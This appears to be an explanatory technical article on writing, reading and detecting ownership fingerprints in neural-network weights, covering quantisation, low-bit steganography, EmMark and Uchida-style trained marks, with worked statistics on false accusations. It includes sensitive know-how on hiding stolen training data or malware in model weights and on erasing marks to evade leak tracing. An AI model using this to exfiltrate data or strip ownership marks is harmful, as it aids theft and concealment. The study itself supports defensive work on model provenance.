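# Fingerprints written into the weights of neural networks: how many bits fit, how they are read, and how they are found

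## What it means to store a fingerprint in a model's weights

A neural network computes its output by arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has them and the network's layout can run the model. A large language model has billions of weights, and its owner can slightly change some of them to encode a short message that only someone with a secret key can read. A mark is a set of bits that an owner has deliberately put into the weights. Many papers call this a white-box watermark. A fingerprint is a mark that differs from copy to copy and so identifies each copy's recipient.

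### Number formats, and why there is room in them

Training software usually stores a weight as a floating-point number, which is binary scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The 32-bit format has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The two common 16-bit formats are float16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and bfloat16, with 8 and 7. Because the exponent sets the scale, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Around a weight of 0.0137, the gap is about 0.000000001 in the 32-bit format, 0.000008 in float16 and 0.00006 in bfloat16.

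People who want a smaller model quantise it, which means that they cut the range of the weights into equal steps and keep only the number of the step, as an integer. Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, write the operation as

w_q = ⌊w/δ⌋ × δ, with δ = 2·w_max / 2^n,

where w_max is the largest absolute weight and n the number of bits. If w_max is 0.5, 8-bit integers have steps of about 0.0039, and the weight 0.0137 becomes 0.0117. With 4 bits there are sixteen steps of 0.0625 each, and the same weight becomes 0. (Practical 4-bit formats set a separate w_max for each small block of weights, so their steps are finer than this.) A model with seven billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, so recipients have a good reason to convert, and a change to a single weight that is much smaller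 than the step will usually vanish when they do.

A model can carry a mark because many settings of its weights work almost equally well. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model of about seven billion weights, and then benchmarked it. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge did not change, and the coding score went from 0.88 to 0.89. The coding score fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Tolerance grew with the size of the model, and a 32-billion-weight version withstood nearly twice as much noise as the 7-billion one. But when Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful change of the same overall length as the random noise, the model lost its abilities at the smallest step they tried. Their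 benchmarks also counted only right and wrong answers. The probabilities that the model assigns to words shift smoothly from the smallest changes onward, so a marked model differs a little from the original even where its benchmark scores are the same.

Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, wrote that networks have more weights than their task needs, and that the surplus can hold a message. They argued that the message had to be embedded during training, because it would be too hard to estimate how editing the weights directly would affect performance. Most of the schemes they reviewed were for image classifiers. The argument is weaker for a large language model, because an owner can add a small, random-looking pattern to the finished weights and then run benchmarks to measure the effect.

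### Proving ownership does not name the leaker

In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers whom it approved case by case. Within days, somebody posted a torrent file on the message board 4chan, and the full model was available on BitTorrent. Meta responded with takedown requests, and Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice that describes the posted copy as an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Meta could therefore identify its own model, but if every approved researcher had downloaded the same files, it could not determine from those files who had passed them on. In June 2023, two US senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution. Senator Josh Hawley's office published their letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

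The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" put an unfamiliar 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people who tried it began to suspect it was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. By then another user had converted the files back into an unquantised version, so any mark in the leaked weights had to survive at least one change of number format within days.

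Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite both leaks and point out that proving a model belongs to the vendor establishes an infringement but not which licensee committed it. In other disputes, proof of ownership is enough. In 2024 the team behind a model called Llama3-V withdrew it after critics showed that it derived from somebody else's openly released model without credit. Everyone had access to the original model, so there was no leaker to identify.

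### Marks, natural traits and tests of the output

Some identifying features of a model arise without anyone adding them deliberately. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares how widely the values spread in certain blocks of weights, a pattern that stays stable through further training. Another such feature is the trace left by the random values from which training started. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces and matched six published Chinese models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*). Identical copies of a file share all of these natural features, so an owner who wants to tell recipients apart has to write something different into each copy.

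(The vocabulary is unsettled. Xu and colleagues call natural traits "intrinsic" fingerprints and written marks "invasive" ones, and note that older papers used "fingerprinting" for the natural kind only.)

An owner can also train a model to give a particular answer to a secret input, and then test a suspect service by sending it that input. This needs no access to the weights, but it limits how much the test can convey. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) compared two schemes that read a string of bits from a network's internals with four that tested outputs, and all four output tests gave only a yes or a no. That gap has narrowed. The scheme of Liu and colleagues names the right licensee at least 98.8% of the time from output probabilities alone, and up to 100% of the time with access to the weights. Output tests can also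 be less reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points to earlier experiments in which tests on the weights clearly outperformed tests on outputs, which vary from one query to the next. Watermarks in generated text commonly come from a bias in how the software picks each word, so a thief who has the weights can avoid the watermark by running them with other software.

After a public leak, an investigator can download the weights, as anyone can. If a firm is quietly running a stolen copy behind its own service, the owner sees only the model's answers. Liu and colleagues name court-ordered disclosure and grey-market purchase as ways to obtain the file, and suggest output tests for the preliminary stage. This sequence seems sensible, since a court will want some reason for suspicion before ordering anyone to hand over a model.

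### Four demands on a mark

A designer wants a large payload (the number of message bits) and little distortion, measured by how far the weights move or how much performance drops. The mark should also survive the changes recipients ordinarily make to a model: fine-tuning (further training), quantisation, and pruning (setting some weights to zero). Li and colleagues present these demands as a triangle, because improving one tends to worsen another. To make a bit sturdier, the designer can spread it over more weights, which leaves less room for other bits, or push each weight further, which increases the distortion. An error-correcting code adds spare bits that let a reader repair misreadings, but these take up space that could hold message bits.

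The fourth requirement is that the fingerprint be hard to find. An attacker who can identify the carrier weights, which hold the fingerprint, can scramble them and leave the rest of the model alone. This requirement conflicts with the need for the fingerprint to survive retraining. Tondi and colleagues make their carrier weights large so that retraining will not erase the fingerprint, but unusually large weights are easy to spot, so they also shape the distribution of the carrier weights to resemble that of the other weights.

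### Reading one bit

Most schemes read a bit in the same way. The key lists which weights are carriers and gives each of them a multiplier, in the simplest case +1 or −1. The reader multiplies each carrier weight by its multiplier and adds up the results:

S = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

The bit is 1 if S is zero or more and 0 if S is negative. Each additional bit has its own row of multipliers. A 2017 scheme introduced this rule to neural networks by training the model until the sums give the intended bits. The example below shows the whole procedure for one bit and eight carriers.

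| Carrier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Original weight | 0.031 | −0.012 | 0.045 | 0.008 | −0.027 | 0.019 | −0.006 | −0.038 | −0.008 |
| Marked weight | 0.035 | −0.016 | 0.041 | 0.012 | −0.023 | 0.015 | −0.002 | −0.042 | +0.024 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.032 | −0.014 | 0.042 | 0.008 | −0.021 | 0.018 | −0.003 | −0.040 | +0.010 |

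The original weights give S = −0.008, which reads as 0. To store a 1 instead, the owner adds 0.004 to each weight whose key entry is +1 and subtracts 0.004 from each of the others. Each shift raises S by 0.004, so S rises by 8 × 0.004 = 0.032, to +0.024. Fine-tuning then moves each weight by up to 0.004. In this example most of those moves lower S, but the bit still reads as 1.

Someone with the wrong key learns nothing from this. For example, the key +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 has the same sign as the true key at four positions and the opposite sign at the other four. The eight shifts therefore cancel, and the sum is +0.002 both before and after marking. The same cancellation lets several bits share one set of weights if their rows of multipliers are nearly unrelated.

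A bit can be read more reliably when it has more carriers. If the owner shifts each of n carriers by s, the sum moves by n·s. The original weights have random signs, so their contribution to the sum grows only like σ√n, where σ is their typical size. If σ = 0.02 and s = 0.001, each shift is one-twentieth of a typical weight. The total shift equals three standard deviations of the original weights' contribution when n = (3 × 20)² = 3,600, and roughly one bit in 740 is read wrongly. Storing 128 bits on separate carriers at this error rate takes 460,800 weights, less than 0.01% of a seven-billion-weight model.

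The rule is an example of blind decoding, which does not require the unmarked weights. An owner who has kept them can subtract them first, so that only later changes to the model add noise. If fine-tuning has moved each weight at random by about 0.002, 36 carriers per bit then give the same margin as 3,600 did with blind decoding.

### How many bits, and the risk of a false accusation

Naming one of 10,000 recipients takes 14 bits, because 13 bits can label only 8,192 recipients and 14 can label 16,384. But a 14-bit mark would be too short to serve as evidence. Reading an unmarked model also produces 14 bits, and since 10,000 of the 16,384 possible values belong to recipients, the result would point to an innocent person or firm 61% of the time. One misread bit in a real mark could also point to the wrong recipient.

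Suppose instead that the owner gives each recipient a random 128-bit string, and accuses a recipient only if the suspect model matches at least 96 bits of that recipient's string. The test then tolerates up to 32 misread bits. If damage to the model raises the bit error rate to 10%, the test misses the true leaker about three times in ten million. At 20% it misses about 7% of the time, and at 25% nearly half the time.

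An unmarked model should match about 64 bits by luck. Chen and colleagues, in their 2018 comparison, did find error rates of around one half when they tried to read marks from unmarked networks. If every bit is a fair coin toss and the tosses are independent, the chance of 96 or more matches with one given recipient is

[C(128,96) + C(128,97) + … + C(128,128)] / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁹,

where C(128,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 128. Multiplied by 10,000 recipients, that is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one chance in 15,600 that an unmarked model incriminates anybody. The multiplication itself assumes nothing about how the recipients' strings relate to each other, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

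Independence between the bits is an assumption that an average error rate of one half does not establish. Suppose the 128 bits are really 32 bits, each written four times, and the four readings of each always agree in an unmarked model. Matching 96 of 128 then amounts to matching 24 of 32, which happens by chance 0.35% of the time, so a false match among 10,000 recipients is nearly certain. If the owner instead chooses every bit of every string by tossing a fair coin, without reference to the suspect model, the number of matches follows the binomial formula exactly, even if the readings are correlated. The same false-match probability applies to an innocent recipient when the suspect file is a copy marked for someone else. It does not apply when recipients combine their copies, which owners need specially designed codes to counter.

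An investigator also has to count every attempt at a match. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings and estimated that the best match from luck alone in a search that large would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. Their weakest reported test reached 20. The threshold of 96 out of 128 is only 5.7 standard deviations above the average. An investigator who tries 1,000 ways of lining up the suspect weights with the key and keeps the best one has to multiply the bound on the probability of a false accusation by 1,000 again, which raises it from one in 15,600 to about 6%.

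## Changing the last digits of stored weights

The most direct way to put a message into a model is to overwrite digits that hardly affect its output. In the 32-bit format, the weight 0.0137 consists of these bits:

0 | 01111000 | 11000000111010111110111

The leading 0 means the number is positive. The next eight bits are 120 in binary, and the format subtracts 127 from it to get an exponent of −7. The 23 fraction bits stand for 0.7536, so the value is 1.7536 × 2⁻⁷, or 0.0137.

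Suppose the owner wants to store the letter A, which most text files encode as 01000001, or 65. These bits replace the weight's last eight fraction bits, 11110111, or 247, so the fraction drops by 182 units. Each unit changes the weight by 2⁻³⁰, or about 0.00000000093, so the weight becomes 0.01369983, a relative change of 0.0012%. In general, replacing the last b fraction bits changes a weight by less than 2^(b−23) of its own size, which is 0.003% for 8 bits, 0.8% for 16 and 50% for 22.

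To read the message, the owner copies the last b bits of each weight listed in the key. This is blind decoding, and it requires no arithmetic. With b = 1, a 128-bit fingerprint fits in 128 weights.

### Low bits, signs and correlations

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov studied a dishonest supplier of training software. A client uses the supplier's code to train a model on private data. The code hides some of that data in the weights, and the supplier reads it out once the client publishes the model. Such a supplier wants to hide millions of bits, far more than a fingerprint needs.

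In the simplest version, the code trains the model normally and then overwrites the low bits of every weight with compressed, encrypted training data. Song and colleagues replaced 18 to 22 bits per weight in models with 300,000 to 2.6 million weights. They stored payloads of 6.6 to 57.2 million bits and recovered every bit correctly, while accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. An image classifier with 460,000 weights held 8.3 million bits, and its accuracy fell from 92.89% to 92.75%. The largest payload contained 70% of the newsgroup posts used to train a text classifier.

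They also tried two methods that work during training. In sign encoding, a positive weight means 1 and a negative weight means 0, so each weight carries one bit. The code adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

P = (λ/n) × Σ |max(0, −wᵢsᵢ)|

Here n is the number of weights, sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight adds nothing to P if its sign is right and adds its size if its sign is wrong, so training pushes wrong-signed weights towards zero and can push them past it. Some never cross zero, and their bits are read incorrectly. Song and colleagues hid greyscale images this way and measured the average error per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. In the 460,000-weight classifier, a strong penalty gave an error of 3.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.58 points. A weaker penalty did not lower accuracy, but the error rose to 36. The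 strong penalty lowered a face-recognition network's accuracy by 2.63 points.

In correlation encoding, the secret is a list of numbers, one for each weight, such as the brightness of an image's pixels. The training code rewards correlation between the weights and the list, so the weights become a rough, rescaled copy of it. At the stronger setting, the pixel errors were between 15 and 39, and accuracy fell by 0.08 to 1.80 points. The method also left traces in the histogram of the weights, which is ordinarily bell-shaped around zero but had a clearly different shape after correlation encoding. Sign encoding made the weights bunch more tightly around zero.

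Signs should survive further training better than low bits. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02 and fine-tuning moves each one at random by about 0.002, only about 3% change sign, and an error-correcting code can repair that. Somewhat more signs would flip in Song and colleagues' models, because more of their weights lie close to zero. Rounding to 4 bits is a bigger threat, since it can turn small weights into 0, which has no sign.

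### Nineteen to twenty-seven bits out of 32

Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, tested how many low bits of each weight a model can do without. They trained ten kinds of model to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. They then overwrote the low bits with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using one more bit per weight each time, and stopped just short of a 1% drop in accuracy. They could overwrite 19 bits per weight in a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network), 20 in a convolutional image network, 22 in logistic regression, 24 in an LSTM (a network for sequences) and 27 in a support vector machine.

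Any count above 23 is surprising, because the fraction has only 23 bits. Overwriting 27 bits destroys the whole fraction and the lower half of the exponent. Each weight keeps only its sign and a very rough size, somewhere in a range whose top is about 65,000 times its bottom. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to the low precision that support vector machines need, but this one seems instead to have sorted programs mainly by the signs of its coefficients.

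The counts for four large image networks also cover only the layers that Agrawal and colleagues had retrained for the new task. In one of these networks, InceptionV3, the 2.1 million retrained weights had 25 spare bits each, while the 21.8 million weights kept from its original training had only 14. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, tested InceptionV3 and eight other image networks on photographs from 1,000 classes. They applied the same 1% limit but set the low bits to zero instead of writing text into them. InceptionV3 had 20 spare bits per weight, and the nine networks ranged from 18 to 24.

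The number of spare bits also depends on the accuracy limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, had earlier found 21 spare bits per weight in the same perceptron for which Agrawal and colleagues found 19. Zhang and colleagues accepted any accuracy above 80%, starting from 84%, and this looser limit accounts for the two extra bits. They also tested a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and found 24 spare bits in each of its 175.7 million weights, or 527 megabytes in total. (They print 3.92 gigabytes because they counted bits as bytes.) Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a language model, but the transformer did the same ten-way sorting and made no mistakes, so it probably had more precision than it needed.

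### Unused precision is not capacity

All these experiments limit how much the model may be damaged, but none changes the file between writing and reading. They measure how much precision the model leaves unused. To call the result a capacity, one would also have to specify what the recipient may do to the weights, and almost anything a recipient does will disturb the last digits.

If fine-tuning moves the weight 0.0137 by just 0.00001, the change is more than 10,000 times the value of the last fraction bit, enough to scramble the last 13 of the 23 fraction bits. A change of 0.002 is over two million times that value and scrambles about 21 of them.

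Changing the number format does similar damage without any training. Conversion to float16 removes the last 13 fraction bits, and conversion to bfloat16 removes the last 16. If a model can spare b of its 23 fraction bits, it can spare b − 13 after conversion to float16 and b − 16 after conversion to bfloat16. The table applies this subtraction to some of the measured values.

| Spare bits at 32 bits | Example | Largest relative change | Left in float16 | Left in bfloat16 |
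| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | InceptionV3, original layers | 0.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | ResNet101, an image network | 3.1% | 5 | 2 |
| 19 | Multilayer perceptron | 6.3% | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | Convolutional network | 12.5% | 7 | 4 |
| 22 | Logistic regression | 50% | 9 | 6 |

Large language models can probably spare a few bits as well. In bfloat16, the gap between values near 0.02 is about 0.00012, so replacing the last three bits moves a weight by at most 0.00085, which is less than the noise of 0.001 that Qwen2.5-7B withstood. Even with two bits per weight, a seven-billion-weight model could hold 14 billion bits, far more than the 128 a fingerprint needs. Converting the model from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight removes this space.

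A 4-bit weight has no spare digits, so changing its last bit moves it by a full step. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) names quantisation and adapter fine-tuning as two routine steps that damage data hidden in the weights of language models. In adapter fine-tuning, a user trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

### Can anyone tell that the low bits have changed?

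Whether a message hidden in the last digits can be detected depends on how random those bits were originally. The first fraction bit of a trained weight is 0 about 58% of the time, because small values are more common than large ones in a bell-shaped distribution, so a weight is more likely to lie in the lower half of the interval between two powers of two. This surplus of zeros halves with each further bit. An encrypted message has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so a simple statistical test is to count the zeros at each position and check whether the expected surplus is missing.

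At position k, the share of zeros exceeds one half by about 0.18/2^k. In a sample of n weights, chance alone moves the share by about 0.5/√n. For the surplus to stand out by three standard deviations, the test therefore needs

n = (1.5 × 2^k / 0.18)².

At the 13th position, n is about 4.6 billion, so in a seven-billion-weight model stored in the 32-bit format, the test can barely detect that someone has replaced the last 11 bits of every weight. It can't detect the change if only the last 10 were replaced. Detecting a change in only the last bit would require almost five million billion weights.

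Shorter formats make the test much easier. If an owner replaces the last three bits of bfloat16 weights, the highest replaced bit is the fifth fraction bit, and about 130,000 altered weights are enough for the test. If a model was trained or rounded in a 16-bit format and then saved at 32 bits, the last 13 or 16 bits of each weight are zero unless they have been altered, so any message there is obvious.

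Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect altered weights, mostly to find malicious files hidden in shared models. Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, used thousands of tiny image networks with about 2,000 weights each, and made copies with between 1 and 23 low bits replaced in every weight. A classifier given the raw weights did consistently well when 18 or more bits were replaced. Another method used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It was trained on the weights of normal models, so altered weights should be harder for it to reconstruct. Classifiers given only the reconstruction error were right 78% to 99% of the time with 23 bits replaced and 54% to 82% with 22. With 20 bits or fewer, they did no better than guessing.

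When very few bits were altered, some of these scores dropped to about 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because each altered network had an unaltered copy with almost the same reconstruction error. If one of the two was in the training data, the classifier would give its label to the other, which always had the opposite label. The low scores therefore don't show that the classifier found anything in the low bits.

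Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, did better with far less training data. They split each 32-bit weight into its four bytes and treated every byte as a grey pixel, which turned the whole model into a picture. They trained an image network on six models, half of them altered, to place clean and altered pictures in separate groups. On designs absent from the training set, with up to 10 million weights, the best version classified every model correctly when 6 or more bits were altered. With 3, 4 and 5 bits, the average accuracy was about 60%, 70% and 80%. On networks of 10 to 100 million weights, accuracy was at least 70% with 6 or more bits and reached 100% only with 16 or more.

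The result for 6 bits is much better than counting zeros could achieve, and it probably reflects the hidden file more than low bits in general. The test on the smaller networks covered only five designs, clean and altered. In the altered versions, Gilkarov and Dubin had filled every weight with repeated copies of one malicious program. Program files usually contain long runs of zeros and repeated patterns, which an image network can pick up. An encrypted mark has no such patterns. A 128-bit fingerprint in a seven-billion-weight model also occupies only one weight in 55 million, so a test of the whole file has almost no chance of detecting it.

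### Why erasing the low bits costs almost nothing

An attacker can remove a low-bit mark without finding it. Song and colleagues pointed out that a client who distrusts the training code can replace the low bits of every weight with random noise. In *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, Dubin (2023) proposed routinely applying random bits or quantisation to downloaded models, even without reason to suspect a hidden file.

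An attacker can erase the mark with little harm to the model for the same reason that the owner can add it with little harm. Suppose an owner replaces the last 16 bits of every weight with an encrypted message and the model works as well as before. The attacker then replaces the same bits with random ones. Because encrypted bits look random, the attacker's file is like one the owner would have produced with a different message, so it should work as well. Marking only a few weights does not prevent this, because the model would still tolerate random values in the last 16 bits of every weight.

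Each bit of the message now has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the new bits are unrelated to the old ones. Repeating the message or adding an error-correcting code can repair scattered errors, but neither can recover the message at this error rate.

The owner's one advantage is that only the owner knows where the mark is. An owner can make a large change to a few thousand weights with little harm to the model. An attacker without the key who wants to wipe out that change has to disturb billions of weights by as much, which harms the model far more. To use this advantage, the owner has to change more significant digits instead of the low bits.

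### Moving an integer weight by one step

In *EmMark*, Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) mark language models already quantised to 8 or 4 bits by moving selected integer weights up or down by one. A step up encodes +1 in the message and a step down encodes −1.

One step is a big change for a small integer. It turns 5 into 6, a rise of 20%, but it turns 1 into 2 and so doubles the weight. Zhang and Koushanfar therefore give each weight a score and prefer the lowest:

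S = α/|W| + β × max(A) / (Aᵢ − min(A))

W is the integer weight. Aᵢ is the strength of the signal that passes through the weight's channel when the unquantised model runs, and max(A) and min(A) are the strongest and weakest signals in the layer. The first term favours large weights. The second favours channels with strong signals, on the reasoning that an attacker who disturbs these will harm the model. The method excludes weights at the top or bottom of the range, since a change might take them outside it. Zhang and Koushanfar set both α and β to 0.5.

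For a 4-bit model with fewer than 6.7 billion weights, EmMark shortlists the 2,000 best weights in each layer and uses a secret random seed to pick 40 of them to carry one bit each. To read the mark, the owner needs the seed, the two coefficients, the original quantised weights and the signal strengths from the unquantised model. The owner uses these to recalculate the positions, then subtracts the original quantised weights from those in the suspect file. Because this requires the original weights, EmMark is not a blind scheme. This is a small burden for a company that keeps its own files, but in a dispute it may have to show them to a court or an expert.

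The tests covered nine models from the OPT and LLaMA-2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion weights. Each layer carried 300 bits in the 8-bit models and 40 in the 4-bit ones, and the owner could read all of them. Zhang and Koushanfar measured damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On average, EmMark did not raise it. When they chose the weights at random instead, perplexity hardly changed in the 8-bit models but rose by about 2 on average in the 4-bit ones. (They report 2.29, but the nine values in their table average 2.03.) Most of that rise came from OPT-2.7B, whose perplexity went from 14.61 to 27.88. Perplexity rose by at most 0.02 in the three LLaMA-2 models, so careful selection seems to matter a lot for some models and very little for others.

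Zhang and Koushanfar also tried SpecMark, an older method that adds small changes to a frequency transform of the weights. It failed on every quantised model because the changes were too small to move any integer by a full step. EmMark could put 100 bits in each of the 192 quantised layers of the 4-bit OPT-2.7B before quality suffered, for a total of 19,200 bits, enough to store a 128-bit fingerprint 150 times.

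The evidence on removal is weaker. In one test, an attacker moved 100 to 500 random weights per layer by one step, and the owner could still read over 99% of the bits. But the layers of OPT-2.7B have about 14 million weights each on average, so 500 random changes per layer would be expected to hit less than one of the model's 7,680 carrier weights, and any mark in secret places would pass this test. It is also strange that 300 changes per layer were enough to break the model, raising its perplexity above 100. Adding a step to a weight already at the top of the range may have wrapped it round to the bottom, a much larger change than one step.

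Zhang and Koushanfar did not test fine-tuning, because adapters do not change the quantised weights. But a user can convert the model to a 16-bit format and merge the adapter into it, which does change the weights. A rough calculation suggests that the mark would usually survive. In a block of weights whose largest value is 0.056, one 4-bit step is 0.008. If merging moves each weight at random by about 0.002, the owner mistakes a step up for a step down about once in 30,000 readings. Quantising again with different steps of about the same size raises this to about once in 500. Random noise of 0.006 would cause errors in 9% of the bits, which a 128-bit fingerprint can easily tolerate. Noise of that size reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero.

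A better attack would concentrate on the weights that EmMark is likely to choose. Zhang and Koushanfar tried this with an attacker who knew the method but not the seed, and who estimated the signal strengths from the quantised model. After 300 changes per layer, the owner could still read over 95% of the bits, and the model's accuracy on standard tests had fallen below 20%. An attacker who knew the exact shortlist of 2,000 weights would change about 15% of the carriers with 300 changes, and would have to change most of the shortlist to make the mark unreadable. The mark's safety therefore depends on how much those changes damage the model, and on the owner keeping the unquantised version secret. If the model is a quantised copy of one that anybody can download, an attacker may be able to repeat the quantisation, compare the two files and find every carrier.

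## Training a model so that secret sums of its weights spell a message

Retraining and rounding scramble the last digits of a network's weights, but they change a secret sum over many weights much less. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced marks that an owner reads from such sums. The owner trains the network both to do its task well and to give each secret sum the sign, positive or negative, that encodes one bit of the message.

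### Averaging a layer's filters

Uchida and colleagues marked image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Each layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across its input to measure how well each patch matches a pattern. In the layer they used most, each filter covers 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels, so it has 576 weights. The layer's 64 filters have 36,864 weights in total.

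Before writing or reading a mark, the owner averages the 64 filters position by position, which gives a list w of M = 576 averages. This helps because an attacker can reorder a layer's filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the network's output, but the averages don't depend on the filters' order. The protection is only partial, because reordering the previous layer's filters also reorders the 64 channels and therefore the entries of w.

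### The extra term in training

The key is a table X of numbers with one row for each of the T message bits and one column for each of the M averages. Row j gives the sum

Sⱼ = Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … + XⱼMwM,

and its sign gives the bit, as in the earlier example with eight carriers. A sign jumps abruptly from one value to the other, which gives training nothing to follow, so during training the sigmoid function takes its place:

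yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Sⱼ)).

This turns a large negative sum into a number near 0 and a large positive sum into a number near 1. Training then minimises

E = E₀ + λE_R, with E_R = −Σ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

E₀ measures the network's mistakes on its own task, and bⱼ is the intended bit. E_R is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. The factor λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much E_R counts in training.

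Suppose a bit should be 1 and its sum is −0.5. Then y is 0.38, and the bit adds 0.97 to E_R. A training step moves each average wᵢ in proportion to (b − y)Xᵢ, which here is 0.62 times its key entry. Averages with positive entries rise and those with negative entries fall, and both changes raise the sum. When the sum has reached 5, y is 0.993 and the factor b − y has shrunk to 0.007. The factor never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the sums after they cross zero, and they end up well past it.

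### Three kinds of key

Uchida and colleagues compared three ways of filling in X. They put 256 bits into a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, while training it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Key | Each row of X | Test error | Average E_R per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mark | | 8.04% | |
| Direct | a single 1, otherwise zeros | 8.21% | 0.124 |
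| Difference | one 1 and one −1, otherwise zeros | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 576 random draws from a bell curve | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

(The formula for E_R adds up the bits, but the printed values must be averages. Before marking, 136 of the 256 bits read wrongly, and each of those contributes at least 0.69, yet the printed value was 1.066.)

The test errors do not separate the three keys. The largest gap between a marked network and the unmarked one is 33 photographs out of 10,000, and two equally good networks would often differ by that many. The weights themselves are better evidence. An average loss of 0.124 corresponds to a sum of about 2, and with the direct key a "sum" is one averaged weight, so training has to push that average up to 2. Uchida and colleagues did find a new peak near 2 in the histogram of the layer's weights. The loss with the random key corresponds to a sum of about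 7.6, but each sum collects small contributions from all 576 averages, and the histogram looked almost unchanged. They used the random key from then on. (Finer statistical tests can still detect it.)

In all these experiments the message was 256 ones. With the random key, the choice of message makes no difference, because reversing the signs in one row of the key turns that row's 1 into a 0 and leaves the row just as random.

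### Why they trained the mark in

They also tried to edit a finished network by looking for the smallest change to w that would give the right signs. A weaker setting left 32% of the bits wrong. A stronger one got every bit right but raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%. There are only 576 averages for 256 bits, so each average has to change a lot.

An owner can add the mark to a finished network by fine-tuning it. When Uchida and colleagues did this, the test error was 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without a mark. They pointed out that an owner could use this method to give each recipient's copy its own message. In tests by the standards body MPAI, the mark was in place after 500 batches of training data on average, and training took about 17% longer. MPAI measured a larger effect on accuracy than Uchida and colleagues had. At λ = 0.01, accuracy changed by 2% of its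 value in one network and 5% in another, and at λ = 1 by 11% and 7%. MPAI reported only the size of each change, so some of these could be gains.

### What the mark survived

Uchida and colleagues could still read all 256 bits after further training the network on CIFAR-10. They could also read them all from a network marked during training on another image set, Caltech-101, and then retrained on CIFAR-10. In *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) extended the further training to 120 passes through the data without a misread bit, but retraining on traffic signs made the mark unreadable.

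Averaging explains much of this. If further training moves every weight in the layer independently by about 0.002, the average of 64 filters moves by only 0.00025, and a sum over 576 averages moves by about 0.006, which is tiny compared with the sums themselves, at around 7.6. MPAI's tests with random noise are consistent with this explanation. The mark was still intact when the noise had raised a network's error by 407%. It also survived rounding to 4 bits, which raised the error by 9% in one network and 13% in the other, and even rounding to 2 bits, which ruined both networks. Training on a new task is a harder test, probably because it moves many weights in a consistent direction, so the changes do not cancel out.

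Uchida and colleagues tested pruning by setting the smallest weights in the marked layer to zero. They misread no bits after removing 65% of the weights and 2 of 256 after removing 80%, but they did not report how well the pruned network worked. Li and colleagues reported this for a larger layer that held 256 bits, from which they removed weights at random. The test error was 8.99% after they removed 30% of the layer's weights, 10.86% after 50% and 21.15% after 70%, and they could still read every bit correctly. A thief who relies on pruning alone will therefore usually ruin the model before erasing the mark.

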